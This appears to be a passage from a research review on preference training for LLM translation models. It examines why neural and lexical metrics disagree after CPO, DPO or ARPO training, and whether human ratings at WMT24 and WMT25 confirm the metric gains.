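On this view, much of the conflict between lexical and neural metrics is a side effect of the training recipe, meaning the choice of candidate systems and the way the loss treats the rejected translation. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues kept CPO as the loss and XCOMET as the optimised metric, but changed where the preference pairs came from. Depending on the source of the pairs, the drop in chrF, a lexical metric, grew, shrank or disappeared for translation out of English. Optimising a neural metric therefore does not always pull translations away from the wording of the references.

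### Removing one candidate system

The original recipe builds its pairs from three candidates: the human reference, GPT-4 and ALMA. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues left out one candidate at a time, rebuilt the pairs from the other two and repeated the training. These are the WMT22 averages for translation out of English. Lower is better for MetricX.

| Candidates for CPO | XCOMET | KIWI-XXL | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
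|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 91.91 | 81.17 | 1.83 | 49.49 | 28.28 |
| All three | 92.75 | 83.60 | 1.64 | 47.69 | 25.63 |
| Without ALMA | 92.74 | 83.13 | 1.65 | 48.54 | 27.17 |
| Without GPT-4 | 92.22 | 83.16 | 1.67 | 46.82 | 24.53 |
| Without references | 92.44 | 81.97 | 1.78 | 50.67 | 28.55 |

Both lexical scores fell whenever the candidates included the references and rose when they did not. Removing the references therefore ended the conflict between the metrics, but it also cut CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL from 2.43 points to 0.80 and its improvement on MetricX from 0.19 to 0.05. The resulting model did about as well as plain SFT on the best of all three candidates, which had reached 81.67 on KIWI-XXL and 50.28 on chrF. On WMT23, CPO kept slightly more of its gain without the references, with KIWI-XXL rising by 1.38 points instead of 3.67 while chrF rose by 1.57 instead of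 falling by 3.02. For translation into English, removing the references barely lowered the neural metric scores.

In translation out of English, the model's overlap with the references fell even though CPO was probably teaching it to prefer them more often than to avoid them. In that direction, the references beat ALMA's translation on XCOMET in about 65% of the sentences that Xu and colleagues compared, and GPT-4's in about 62%. Across the whole preference dataset, the rejected translations overlapped with the references more than the chosen ones did (78.48 chrF against 75.95), because references often lost the comparison. But those averages combine both directions, and the references scored worst in translation into English, where chrF did not fall.

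### Always choosing the same system

A second experiment tested this more directly. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues built three datasets in which one system always supplied the chosen translation. The rejected translation came from another system and had a lower XCOMET score. If no other system's translation scored lower, they discarded the sentence. The table again covers WMT22 translation out of English.

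| Always chosen | Loss | XCOMET | KIWI-XXL | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | none | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 | 28.28 |
| ALMA | SFT | 91.94 | 81.21 | 49.35 | 28.26 |
| ALMA | CPO | 91.75 | 81.06 | 48.56 | 27.60 |
| Reference | SFT | 92.35 | 81.94 | 50.12 | 28.73 |
| Reference | CPO | 86.97 | 80.01 | 39.81 | 17.62 |
| GPT-4 | SFT | 91.96 | 80.83 | 50.73 | 28.89 |
| GPT-4 | CPO | 90.50 | 78.81 | 50.22 | 27.00 |

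When the reference was always the chosen translation, CPO made the model worse on every average in the table. The same happened for translation into English, where chrF fell from 58.53 to 48.75 and KIWI-XXL from 80.86 to 77.86. SFT on the same references improved all four out-of-English scores, so the damage came from contrasting the references with machine output, not from the references themselves.

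The average obscures how differently the same recipe affected each language. XCOMET fell by about 12 points for Czech and 13 for Icelandic, which suggests that the translations had broken down. German and Russian showed the familiar conflict between metrics. XCOMET rose slightly and MetricX improved (from 1.22 to 1.12 for German and from 2.04 to 1.73 for Russian), but BLEU fell by a third for German and by 39% for Russian.

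When the GPT-4 translation was always the chosen one, chrF rose by 0.73 while XCOMET, KIWI-XXL and BLEU all fell. When chrF was used to pick the pairs and the references were left out, chrF rose to 51.11 but KIWI-XXL dropped to 79.37. So lexical and neural scores can also diverge in the opposite direction, with chrF rising as neural scores fall.

As with the collapse on chrF pairs, the likely reason is that when one system always supplies the preferred translation, the model can reduce the loss just by imitating that system's style. This shortcut is less useful in the ordinary recipe, where the preferred system changes from sentence to sentence. The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because fixing the preferred system also changed the number of pairs and the quality of the chosen translations.

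### Pairs from the model's own samples

The single-system recipe removes differences between systems, because all its candidates are samples from the base model. XCOMET ranks 50 sampled translations of each sentence. The chosen translation is a fixed number of places above the model's ordinary output, and the rejected one is a fixed number below. For example, if 30 samples score below the ordinary output, the chosen translation might be the 45th from the bottom and the rejected one the 10th. Changing these distances changes the quality of the pairs and the gap between the two translations in each.

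For a fair comparison, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues first matched the quality of the three-system pairs. The rejected translations averaged 87.8 on XCOMET and the chosen ones 97.3, compared with 87.9 and 97.2 in the original data. They then searched for a better combination of chosen and rejected quality. The table shows the results of CPO for translation out of English.

| Source of the pairs | KIWI-XXL, WMT22 | MetricX, WMT22 | chrF, WMT22 | BLEU, WMT22 | KIWI-XXL, WMT23 | chrF, WMT23 |
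|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 81.17 | 1.83 | 49.49 | 28.28 | 73.08 | 47.31 |
| Three systems | 83.60 | 1.64 | 47.69 | 25.63 | 76.75 | 44.29 |
| Own samples, matched quality | 82.91 | 1.69 | 49.02 | 27.74 | 76.01 | 46.65 |
| Own samples, best quality | 83.47 | 1.66 | 49.11 | 27.57 | 76.87 | 46.48 |

On WMT22, the best version kept 95% of the KIWI-XXL gain with about a fifth of the chrF loss. This result is stronger evidence for the recipe view than removing the references, which lost most of the neural gain. It also fits the experiment by Uhlig and colleagues, who drew every candidate from the model itself and found that BLEU rose along with the neural metrics.

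### How good the chosen and rejected translations should be

Nine datasets combined chosen translations averaging 93.6, 95.8 or 98.2 on XCOMET with rejected ones averaging 75.4, 84.5 or 92.2. ALMA's ordinary output on the same sentences scored 93.1. CPO worked best with the highest chosen quality and the middle rejected quality, about 5% above and 10% below the ordinary output. Results were worse when the chosen translation was hardly better than the ordinary output, when the rejected one was very good or very bad, or when the two were too far apart.

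The differences were small. When the best translations were chosen and the worst rejected, the trained model averaged 90.9 on XCOMET over all ten directions, compared with a little over 91 for the best setting and about 90 before training. The grid measured only XCOMET, the optimised metric. Improving the quality of the pairs raised KIWI-XXL by 0.56 points but chrF by only 0.09, so most of the protection for chrF came from using the model's own samples.

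Experiments outside translation point to a similar optimum. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers to each prompt from general-purpose models and scored them with a reward model. They picked answers at seven points in the score range, built all 21 kinds of pair and trained four models on each kind with DPO. The models usually did best when trained to prefer an answer scoring two standard deviations above the mean to one scoring two standard deviations below it. With such pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 48.18% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, about 3 percentage points more than with the usual pairs of best and worst answers. The best-and-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss, which suggests overfitting.

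*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) instead argues that the quality of the chosen answers sets the limit on performance, and that making the rejected answers worse helps little once they clearly differ in quality from the chosen ones. In translation, *A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models* (2024) found that high-contrast pairs and accurate quality scores made preference learning more effective. These results are compatible with the grid if contrast helps only up to a point.

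### Differences in style between systems

To explain why pairs from one model do less harm to lexical scores, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that translations from the same model have similar properties, so a preference between them is less likely to cause large changes in wording. Pairs from different systems differ in vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation as well as in quality, and the loss doesn't separate quality from the other differences. A direct test of this hypothesis would compare pairs from different systems after matching them for style.

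*Tower+* (2025) offers some indirect support. It reports that DPO gave little or no improvement in translation over SFT, while weighted preference optimisation, which gives more weight to pairs the current model is likely to produce, did better. But the comparison doesn't isolate style, and the training data mixed several sources.

### Falling probability of the chosen translation

The DPO loss is a second possible mechanism, because it can fall while the chosen and rejected outputs both become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the drop in the chosen output's probability likelihood displacement. Displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to outputs that are just as good and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

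Researchers have measured the effect directly in general language models. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked GPT-2 Medium during training on 100 pairs of chatbot answers. Between the first and the thousandth pass, the average log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected answers fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap grew elevenfold, which is what the loss is designed to achieve, but the chosen answers became far less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the fall also occurs on test data. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), probability moved from both answers to other outputs to which the model already gave high probability.

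*Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces part of the problem to the logarithm in DPO's loss. Cutting the rejected answer's probability from 10% to 1% widens the gap between the two answers as much as raising the chosen answer's probability from 10% to 100%, and is usually easier.

Benign displacement would lower BLEU without harming translations, because the model would replace wording close to the reference with other correct wording. Xu and colleagues interpret ALMA's drop in BLEU this way. Catastrophic displacement would introduce errors. Displacement could therefore explain why overlap with the reference falls, but whether translation quality also falls would depend on which kind occurred.

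It is also less certain that displacement occurs under CPO, which adds an SFT term to hold up the chosen translation. Differentiating the CPO loss gives the strength of the two pushes:

upward push on log P(chosen) = 1 + w

downward push on log P(rejected) = w

w = β × σ(−β × [log P(chosen) − log P(rejected)])

Since w can't exceed β, which is 0.1 in the ALMA experiments, the upward push is at least 11 times as strong as the downward one. The difference is smaller if the software averages the SFT term over the word pieces of a sentence. With 40 pieces, that term contributes 0.025 to the upward push instead of 1. For two equally probable translations, w is 0.05, so the upward push is 0.075 and the downward one is 0.05. This leaves much more room for displacement. The measurements above all concern DPO, and recording the same probabilities during CPO training on translation pairs would show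 whether the findings also apply to CPO.

### Over-rejection and the adaptive penalty

Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *X-ALMA*, propose a mechanism specific to translation. The two translations in a pair often differ by only a few words, so pushing down the whole rejected translation also pushes down most of the chosen one. They call this over-rejection and suspect that it drives the model's writing style away from the chosen translations. Their remedy is ARPO, which multiplies the rejected term of the CPO loss by a weight τ:

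ARPO loss = −log σ( β × [ log P(chosen) − τ × log P(rejected) ] ) − log P(chosen)

τ = min( e^(1.5 × z) − 1, 1 )

Here z is the absolute difference between the two translations' average log-probabilities per word piece. When z is 0.1, the weight τ is 0.16. When z is about 0.46 or higher, τ is 1 and the loss is the same as CPO's.

The table compares losses on the same preference data, starting from a model already trained with SFT. The scores are averages across Estonian, Finnish, Georgian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

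| Training | BLEU, out of English | COMET-22, out of English | BLEU, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.5 | 90.1 | 32.1 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 53.6 | 7.1 |
| DPO with SFT term | 23.5 | 90.2 | 27.8 |
| CPO | 22.2 | 90.2 | 26.5 |
| ARPO | 27.8 | 90.6 | 32.2 |

CPO lowered X-ALMA's BLEU by 4.3 points out of English and 5.6 into English. To avoid favouring the metrics used in evaluation, the X-ALMA team always rejected the model's own translation and preferred the human reference or, for languages with plenty of data, GPT-4o's revision of the model's translation. No neural metric chose the pairs, so a bias in XCOMET or KIWI-XXL can't have entered through the labels. This is among the best evidence that the recipe alone can lower lexical scores. The drop is less surprising given that the reference was often the chosen translation, and that arrangement did the most damage in Gisserot-Boukhlef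 and colleagues' experiments.

According to Xu, Murray and colleagues, CPO's translations varied more in style than ARPO's, and many were accurate, but the larger shifts in style introduced some errors. Their results show that weakening the rejected term helps, but they don't establish that over-rejection is the reason. Pairs sampled from a single model are probably more alike than pairs from different systems, so they should do more damage if similar pairs are the main problem, but they did less damage in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' experiments. Also, z compares probabilities rather than words, so two quite different translations get a weight of zero if the model assigns them equal probability.

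### Later tests of the loss

When Dragomir and colleagues tested ARPO on GemmaX2-9B, BLEU rose for translation out of English but fell for translation into English. They also tested a version that measures the similarity of the two translations with COMET-22 instead of comparing their probabilities. It scored 38.56 BLEU out of English and 41.31 into English, both higher than the untrained model. Its COMET-22 gains were close to those of the other methods.

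The improvement may come from penalising rejected translations less. If COMET-22 rates the similarity of a pair at 90, this version gives the rejected translation a weight of only about 0.05. A stronger setting of the same penalty gives it a weight of about 0.82. In a separate test on English to Romanian with Gemma2-9B, that stronger setting lowered BLEU from 38.33 to 37.29 and COMET-22 from 90.59 to 90.34. In ordinary ARPO, strengthening the preference term by setting β to 0.5 instead of the default lowered BLEU from 38.18 to 35.62, but COMET-22 only from 90.54 to 90.26. The contrastive part of the loss clearly affects lexical overlap, whether or not the similarity of the pairs matters.

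Weaker rejection did not lower the scores from an LLM judge either. When GPT-5.1 graded Gemma2-9B's translations out of English, CPO received 85.40, ARPO 88.84 and the version based on COMET-22 similarity 90.23.

However, a falling probability for the chosen translation is not necessarily harmful. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) is about training a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on human corrections of older systems' translations. The corrected translations were mostly worse than the new model's own, but better in style and fluency. DPO treats each correction as the better answer without controlling whether its probability rises or falls, and it brought no gain.

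The StalePO method tends to lower the probability of both the correction and the older translation, penalising the older one more. It also includes a term that stops the new model's own output from becoming less probable, and a constraint on each word piece. For English to Hindi, the share of segments that passed all seven of an LLM judge's quality checks rose by 14.9 percentage points, although the pass rate for accuracy fell by 5.4 points. Lowering both probabilities without the added term and constraint achieved almost nothing, so the improvement evidently depends on which outputs gain the probability that these two translations lose.

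Dhaipule and colleagues warn that CPO's SFT term would be harmful here because it imitates the chosen translation. They did not test CPO, and plain SFT on the corrections gave a small overall gain of 1.8 points. They also left out BLEU because a correct translation in a more conversational style would overlap less with the older corrections.

### What the recipe does not explain

Even the best single-system pairs did not fully remove the drop in lexical metrics. chrF fell by 0.38 points on WMT22 and by 0.83 on WMT23. On WMT22, it fell most in Czech, by 1.18 points, but rose by 0.25 in Russian. On WMT23, BLEU fell by 1.71 points in German, 1.07 in Czech and 0.17 in Russian.

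The remaining drop is hard to attribute to the wording of the pairs. In the best single-system dataset, the chosen translations overlapped more with the references than the rejected ones did (57.56 chrF against 54.93), so a model that learned this preference should have moved closer to the references. The chosen samples overlapped slightly less than ALMA's ordinary output (58.33), so imitating them could lower chrF slightly. But in the dataset with matched quality, SFT on the chosen samples alone left chrF almost unchanged at 49.41, while CPO reduced it to 49.02. The rejected translations therefore had some effect even without a difference between systems.

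Lexical scores can fall even when a method uses the model's own outputs. Tan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model lost BLEU during reinforcement learning on its own translations, and Pombal and colleagues lowered chrF just by using COMET-22 to select among one model's samples. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from the metric being optimised or from how strongly a method optimises it.

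The three mechanisms also don't predict the difference between translation directions. With the same three candidate systems and the same loss, CPO lowered chrF out of English but raised it into English. In *X-ALMA*, BLEU fell in both directions. Different references and different amounts of training data per language might account for this.

Changing the source of the pairs does not correct wrong labels either. *M²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined translations that omit or invent content. For translations that preserved between 30% and 80% of the source, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET scores no longer rose reliably with the amount preserved. Such errors can occur as easily in samples from one model as in output from several.

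Wang and colleagues therefore multiply the KIWI-XXL score by 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1, depending on how fully an LLM judges the translation to match the source. A fluent translation with a score of 90 that misses most of the content would drop to 27 or lower. Their full method, which also trains on several pairs per sentence, raised GemmaX2-9B's average XCOMET score on WMT23 from 87.16 to 89.67, compared with 88.59 for ordinary CPO. Half the candidates came from GPT-4o-mini and half from the model itself. The main results include no lexical metric, so they don't show whether better labels also reduce the conflict.

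Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues evaluated their models only with automatic metrics, so it is unclear why their single-system recipe makes the metrics agree better. It may prevent errors, or it may merely keep the model closer to its original wording. Similarly, the KIWI-XXL gain lost by removing the references could have been real quality learned from human translators or an inflated score.

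## Whether human raters confirm the gains

When BLEU falls and the neural metrics rise, asking people who read both languages is the most direct way to find out whether the translations improved. Few teams do this, and most that do cover only one language direction. The strength of each study's evidence depends on who the raters were, how many translations they saw, and whether the metrics gave conflicting results for those translations.

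### Two early results

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, refined a conventionally trained model by reinforcement learning, with a sentence-level variant of BLEU as the reward. For English to French, this raised the BLEU score of their strongest system from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters then scored 500 translations on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average fell from 4.46 to 4.44. The team suggested that the sample was too small, that the BLEU gain was too small for raters to notice, or that BLEU did not match what raters value. The second explanation fits later estimates well, since human raters normally agree with a difference of 0.8 BLEU points about which system is better only about 60% of the time.

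In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022) translated between English and German, using MBR decoding to optimise BLEURT, a neural metric. BLEU scores were lower than with ordinary decoding, but professional translators who marked errors under MQM rated the BLEURT-selected translations significantly better.

Raters do not always prefer translations selected with a neural metric, and their preference can depend on the model and the language. In a small test at WMT22, they found fewer errors in German translations selected with BLEU than in those selected with BLEURT. When Kovacs and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemini as the translation model, selection with a single neural metric did not generally beat greedy decoding.

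### ALMA-13B-R from Chinese to English

Xu and colleagues ran the best-known human test of a preference-tuned translation model, using ALMA. They drew 400 of the 1,875 Chinese-to-English test sentences from WMT22 and showed four bilingual raters the translations from before and after CPO, in random order. The raters scored translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), with 4 meaning that a translation largely kept the meaning but had minor problems. The average score rose from 4.86 before CPO to 5.16 after it.

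The published win rates, 62.5% for the old model and 77.8% for the new one, count every tie as a win for both. The new model's translation scored higher in 37.5% of the sentences (roughly 150) and lower in about 22% (roughly 89), and the two tied in about 40%. If neither model were better, a split this uneven between wins and losses would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

The metrics disagreed here, and the raters preferred the new model, in line with KIWI-XXL. BLEU fell from 25.46 to 23.23, which would normally mean nearly 80% agreement that the old model was better. KIWI-XXL rose from 74.41 to 77.17, which would normally mean more than 90% agreement that the new one was better.

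The test does not measure how far raters agree, because each rater scored a different set of 100 sentences. A harsh or lenient rater would not distort the comparison much, though, because the same person scored both versions of each sentence.

The choice of which translation direction to rate matters more. Of the five languages that ALMA translates into English, Chinese had the largest BLEU loss and by far the largest KIWI-XXL gain, 2.76 points compared with 0.24 to 0.78 for the other four. Raters might not have noticed any difference in the other four. Xu and colleagues collected no ratings for translation out of English, where BLEU fell much further.

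The paper presents the result as direct proof that the model had not merely learned the metrics' biases. The result does show that the Chinese-to-English gain was not all bias. But raters' preference for the new model can't show how much of the 2.76-point rise reflected better translation, and it is little evidence about directions where BLEU fell twice as much.

### KIWI-22 selection from English to Japanese

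Tan and colleagues asked people to judge the output of five Qwen2.5 models, each with and without KIWI-22 selection. The raters used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking the errors in each translation and then scoring it from 0 to 100. Four bilingual annotators rated all 50 segments sampled for each model size, which is better than having one rater per sentence. The human reference translations scored 73.49 on average.

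| Model size | One random sample | Best of 1,024 by KIWI-22 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.53 |
| 7B | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.76 |
| 14B | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.62 |
| 32B | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.88 |
| 72B | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.16 |

Selection helped at every model size, but the two largest models gained the least, which makes sense if KIWI-22 is better at avoiding bad samples than at ranking good ones. This may also explain why Kovacs and colleagues found so little benefit with Gemini, although their baseline was also stronger than a random sample.

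The lexical metrics and the raters disagreed on how the models compare. Averaged over six well-resourced directions, BLEU and chrF++ peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly, and no small model with selection overtook a larger one without it. The raters, however, put the 3-billion-parameter model with selection above single samples from both the 7-billion and the 14-billion model. Tan and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that small models with selection consistently beat larger ones without it. The 3-billion model stayed below the 32-billion one, and the 7-billion model below the 72-billion one.

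With only 50 segments, small differences mean little. Without selection, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model's mean score was about a point lower than the 3-billion-parameter model's, but its median was more than three points higher.

This disagreement is also milder than ALMA's, because the lexical scores, BLEU and chrF++, mostly stayed level instead of falling. They fell sharply only for English to Icelandic, where the selected texts mixed in words from other languages. Nobody rated those translations, but the lower scores reflected a real fault.

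### Preference pairs and final output in English to Spanish

*Cross-Preference Learning* reports two human studies, both on English to Spanish with 200 examples and annotators who did not know which system had produced which translation. The first is unusual because it examined the training data. Annotators scored both translations in each sampled preference pair, which had been labelled with COMET-22 and its document-level version. The chosen translations averaged 74.97 out of 100 and the rejected ones 72.79. Annotators scored the chosen translation higher in 112 pairs, the rejected one higher in 66, and the two equally in 22.

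COMET-22's labels were better than chance, but in a third of the pairs they trained the model to prefer the translation that people liked less. The team had already discarded pairs with nearly equal scores, and COMET-22 used a reference translation. Labels from a QE metric, which has no reference, could well be worse on unfiltered pairs.

The second study compared the final model, built on Qwen3-8B, with an SFT-only version. Both models can translate a sentence alone or together with the text before it. The human scores below come from the 200 sampled sentences, and the metric scores come from the whole Spanish test set.

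| Input and training | COMET-22 | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone, SFT | 87.82 | 43.57 | 73.83 |
| Sentence alone, preference training | 88.47 | 44.22 | 73.89 |
| With context, SFT | 87.86 | 43.62 | 73.44 |
| With context, preference training | 88.51 | 44.24 | 74.34 |

COMET-22 rose by 0.65 points both with and without context, and human raters normally agree with a gain of that size more than 80% of the time. The human score rose by 0.90 points with context but by only 0.06 without it. The paper describes these results as genuine gains that people perceive, but a 0.06-point rise is weak evidence of that for the sentence-level model. GPT-5, used as an LLM judge, gave much larger gains of 1.58 points with context and 1.99 without it, on its own 100-point scale and a larger sample.

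These ratings can't show whether BLEU or COMET-22 better matches human judgement, because both metrics rose in Spanish. The metrics conflicted in Italian, where preference training lowered BLEU by 0.97 points for single sentences and raised COMET-22 by 0.65, but nobody rated the Italian translations.

The experiment that used BLEU to choose the preference pairs comes from the same paper. Averaged over six target languages, the model trained on BLEU-ranked pairs scored 86.96 on COMET-22 without context and 87.16 with it, compared with 87.99 and 88.06 for the standard method. SFT alone had reached 87.11 and 87.15, so preference training on BLEU-ranked pairs brought essentially no COMET-22 gain. This is evidence of poor carry-over from BLEU to COMET-22, but no human raters compared the two preference-trained models.

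### Automatic and human rankings at WMT24

The annual WMT competition provides far more human ratings than any single team can collect. It ranks many systems first by automatic metrics and then by human ratings, so a system that places lower in the second ranking has probably gained from metric interference. But the competition compares rival systems and rarely includes the same model before its metric training. A system can fall several places even if that training improved its translations.

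Tower-v2-70B with COMET-22 selection led all 11 WMT24 language pairs on automatic metrics but not in the human evaluation, in which professional annotators used ESA (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). In English to Chinese, the direction that Pombal and colleagues analysed in detail, human raters ranked GPT-4 first. This result shows the inflation that MINTADJUST tries to remove, but it doesn't mean that MBR decoding made Tower's translations worse.

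### A metric-trained system at WMT25

The contrast was sharper a year later. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking, AutoRank, for 15 of 16 language pairs. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning with two rewards, the largest version of XCOMET and GEMBA, which prompts an LLM (here DeepSeek V3) to grade translations. These rewards closely resembled three of AutoRank's five components, XCOMET and the two LLM judges.

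*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings by professional translators, linguists, students or experienced crowd workers, depending on the language. The raters used ESA for 14 language pairs, with about 330 to 450 ratings per system, and MQM for the other two. The table compares Shy-hunyuan-MT with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall. A rank such as 2–4 means the ratings can't clearly separate the system from its neighbours. The human reference is also ranked.

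| Direction | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human rank of Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean (MQM) | −2.5 | −2.7 | 1–3 |
| English to Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| English to Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| English to Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 91.8 | 92.9 | 2–3 |
| English to Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 | 2–4 |
| English to Serbian | 92.2 | 94.2 | 2–4 |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | −6.1 | −4.4 | 3–7 |
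| English to Ukrainian | 88.4 | 90.3 | 4–5 |
| Czech to German | 87.2 | 90.7 | 4–7 |
| English to Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English to Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| English to Maasai | 4.8 | 9.8 | 6 |
| English to Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | 11–16 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 94.9 | 19 |

The raters put Shy-hunyuan-MT in or near the top group for seven pairs, and it beat Gemini outright in Chinese. It was also the best openly released system with up to 20 billion parameters in ten pairs. A model this small could not have done so well by exploiting the metrics alone. But AutoRank gave it a clear lead almost everywhere, and the raters largely did not confirm that lead. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the rewards used in training may explain why AutoRank and the raters differed.

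For Egyptian Arabic, the trained metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first, while GPT-4.1 ranked Gemini above it. Human raters also preferred Gemini, but GPT-4.1's score of 75.0 for Shy-hunyuan-MT was still far too high for translations that the raters scored at 3.2. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the requested Egyptian dialect. A metric that doesn't take the target language as input cannot penalise this.

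For Bhojpuri and Maasai, AutoRank used only chrF++, a lexical metric, because the organisers did not trust neural metrics on languages with so little data. In Bhojpuri, the top three systems by chrF++ were also the raters' top three machine systems, and both rankings placed Shy-hunyuan-MT far down the list. In Maasai, chrF++ ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first and the raters ranked it sixth, although they scored even the human reference below 10 out of 100.

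The WMT25 ratings also suggest that a lower BLEU score can mean a better translation in some language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT outscored the human reference in seven of the 15 pairs that had one. In Russian, it scored 80.2 and the reference scored 70.5, so a system could improve by moving away from the reference. In Icelandic, the reference scored 87.5, about 24 points more than Shy-hunyuan-MT, so moving away from it would more likely have introduced errors.

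Human raters ranked some other systems that relied on metrics lower than the automatic scores did, and some higher. In2x, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with MBR decoding, had the second-best automatic score for English to Japanese, but the raters placed it twelfth among the machine systems. Algharb, which combined preference tuning with MBR decoding and QE, rose from fourth in the automatic ranking to first in the human ranking for English to Chinese, and from seventh to second among the machine systems for English to Japanese.

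### Command A with and without tuning

One pair of systems at WMT25 comes close to a before-and-after test. The pair is Cohere's unmodified general model, Command A, and CommandA-WMT, a version with preference tuning, MBR decoding and a reasoning step. The table covers the seven directions in which people rated both, leaving out Maasai because neither system produced usable translations. Lower AutoRank scores are better.

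| Direction | AutoRank: Command A | CommandA-WMT | Human score: Command A | CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English to Korean (MQM) | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
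| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank ranked the tuned version above the original in every direction. Human raters agreed in five directions, though the official ranks of the two versions overlap in Italian and Korean. In Czech to German, the raters slightly preferred the original. In Egyptian Arabic, the automatic score improved but the changes more than halved the human score, probably because the output drifted towards Modern Standard Arabic.

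The size of an automatic gain was a poor predictor of the size of the human-rated gain. Italian had the largest AutoRank improvement, at 5.8, but its human-rated gain was 2.3 points. Czech improved by 5.2 in AutoRank and by 6.2 points in human ratings.

This comparison also has weaknesses. The organisers prompted Command A with a generic instruction, while Cohere prepared its own entry, so some of the difference may come from the prompt. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of preference tuning from that of MBR decoding. Command A was one of the two LLM judges in AutoRank, which may have favoured both versions. The Italian raters were Cohere employees.

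### How far the raters agree with each other

Human ratings also contain errors. At WMT25, all annotators for a language rated a common set of translations, and the organisers calculated the correlation between their scores. It was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic and 0.85 for Bhojpuri, but only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. The ratings that most strongly contradict the metrics are therefore also the most consistent. People easily agree that a translation in the wrong dialect is bad, but find it much harder to agree on which of two good Chinese translations is better. Algharb's first place in Chinese, with 88.4 points to Shy-hunyuan-MT's 88.2, is therefore weak evidence. Command A's results for English to Czech depend on one annotator's ratings, and its results for Czech to German depend on another's.

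A researcher with translation experience rechecked the Serbian translations and found further problems with the official ratings. Some annotators had missed obviously wrong words, marked correct passages as errors, or lowered scores because a text was in Latin instead of Cyrillic script. The researcher then re-rated 40 documents for nine of the translations, including the human one. Shy-hunyuan-MT stayed near the top, behind Gemini and close to GPT-4.1 and the human translation.

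This second evaluation also recorded passages that departed from the wording of the source but kept its full meaning and sounded natural in Serbian. They made up about 3.5% of the words in Shy-hunyuan-MT's output and 4.2% in the human translation, compared with around 1% or less for most of the other systems. At least one metric-trained model therefore produced good paraphrases of the kind Xu and colleagues credit to ALMA, and a lexical metric could easily penalise them. GemTrans, another system trained with reinforcement learning, had the highest share at 5.7%, but errors, many of them in grammatical agreement, covered 9.6% of its words. Free wording and real errors can increase together, and a fall in BLEU doesn't distinguish between them.

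### Disagreements that nobody has rated

Human raters preferred translations with lower BLEU and higher neural scores in the two clearest cases, BLEURT selection between English and German and ALMA from Chinese to English. The results of Kovacs and colleagues, whose selected translations also overlapped less with the references, suggest the opposite.

None of these studies had raters compare a preference-tuned model with its starting point in a direction out of English where BLEU had clearly fallen, although such cases are central to the dispute. These cases include all five of ALMA's out-of-English directions, the CPO models of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the CPO version of X-ALMA, and the 7-billion-parameter model that Tan and colleagues trained with a KIWI-XL reward. Uhlig and colleagues had professionals check translations into Japanese and Lithuanian after preference training,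 but BLEU had risen there along with the neural metrics.

Human raters have not compared the training recipes either. Having raters mark individual errors could show whether training on a model's own samples prevents mistakes or only preserves the model's wording.

Czech and Icelandic would be good languages to start with in a human evaluation of ALMA. In both, CPO raised ALMA's KIWI-XXL score and lowered its BLEU score. At WMT25, however, a metric-trained system beat the human reference in Czech but fell far short of it in Icelandic, so human raters might well confirm ALMA's gain in only one of the two languages.

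## Whether stronger optimisation breaks the agreement between metrics

Preference training teaches a model from a fixed set of translations, most of them at least usable. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new translations, and training reinforces whatever the metric scores highly, which can include text that no translator would write. Longer and stronger training makes the model more likely to find outputs that the metric overrates, so reinforcement learning is a harder test than preference training of whether gains carry over to other metrics.

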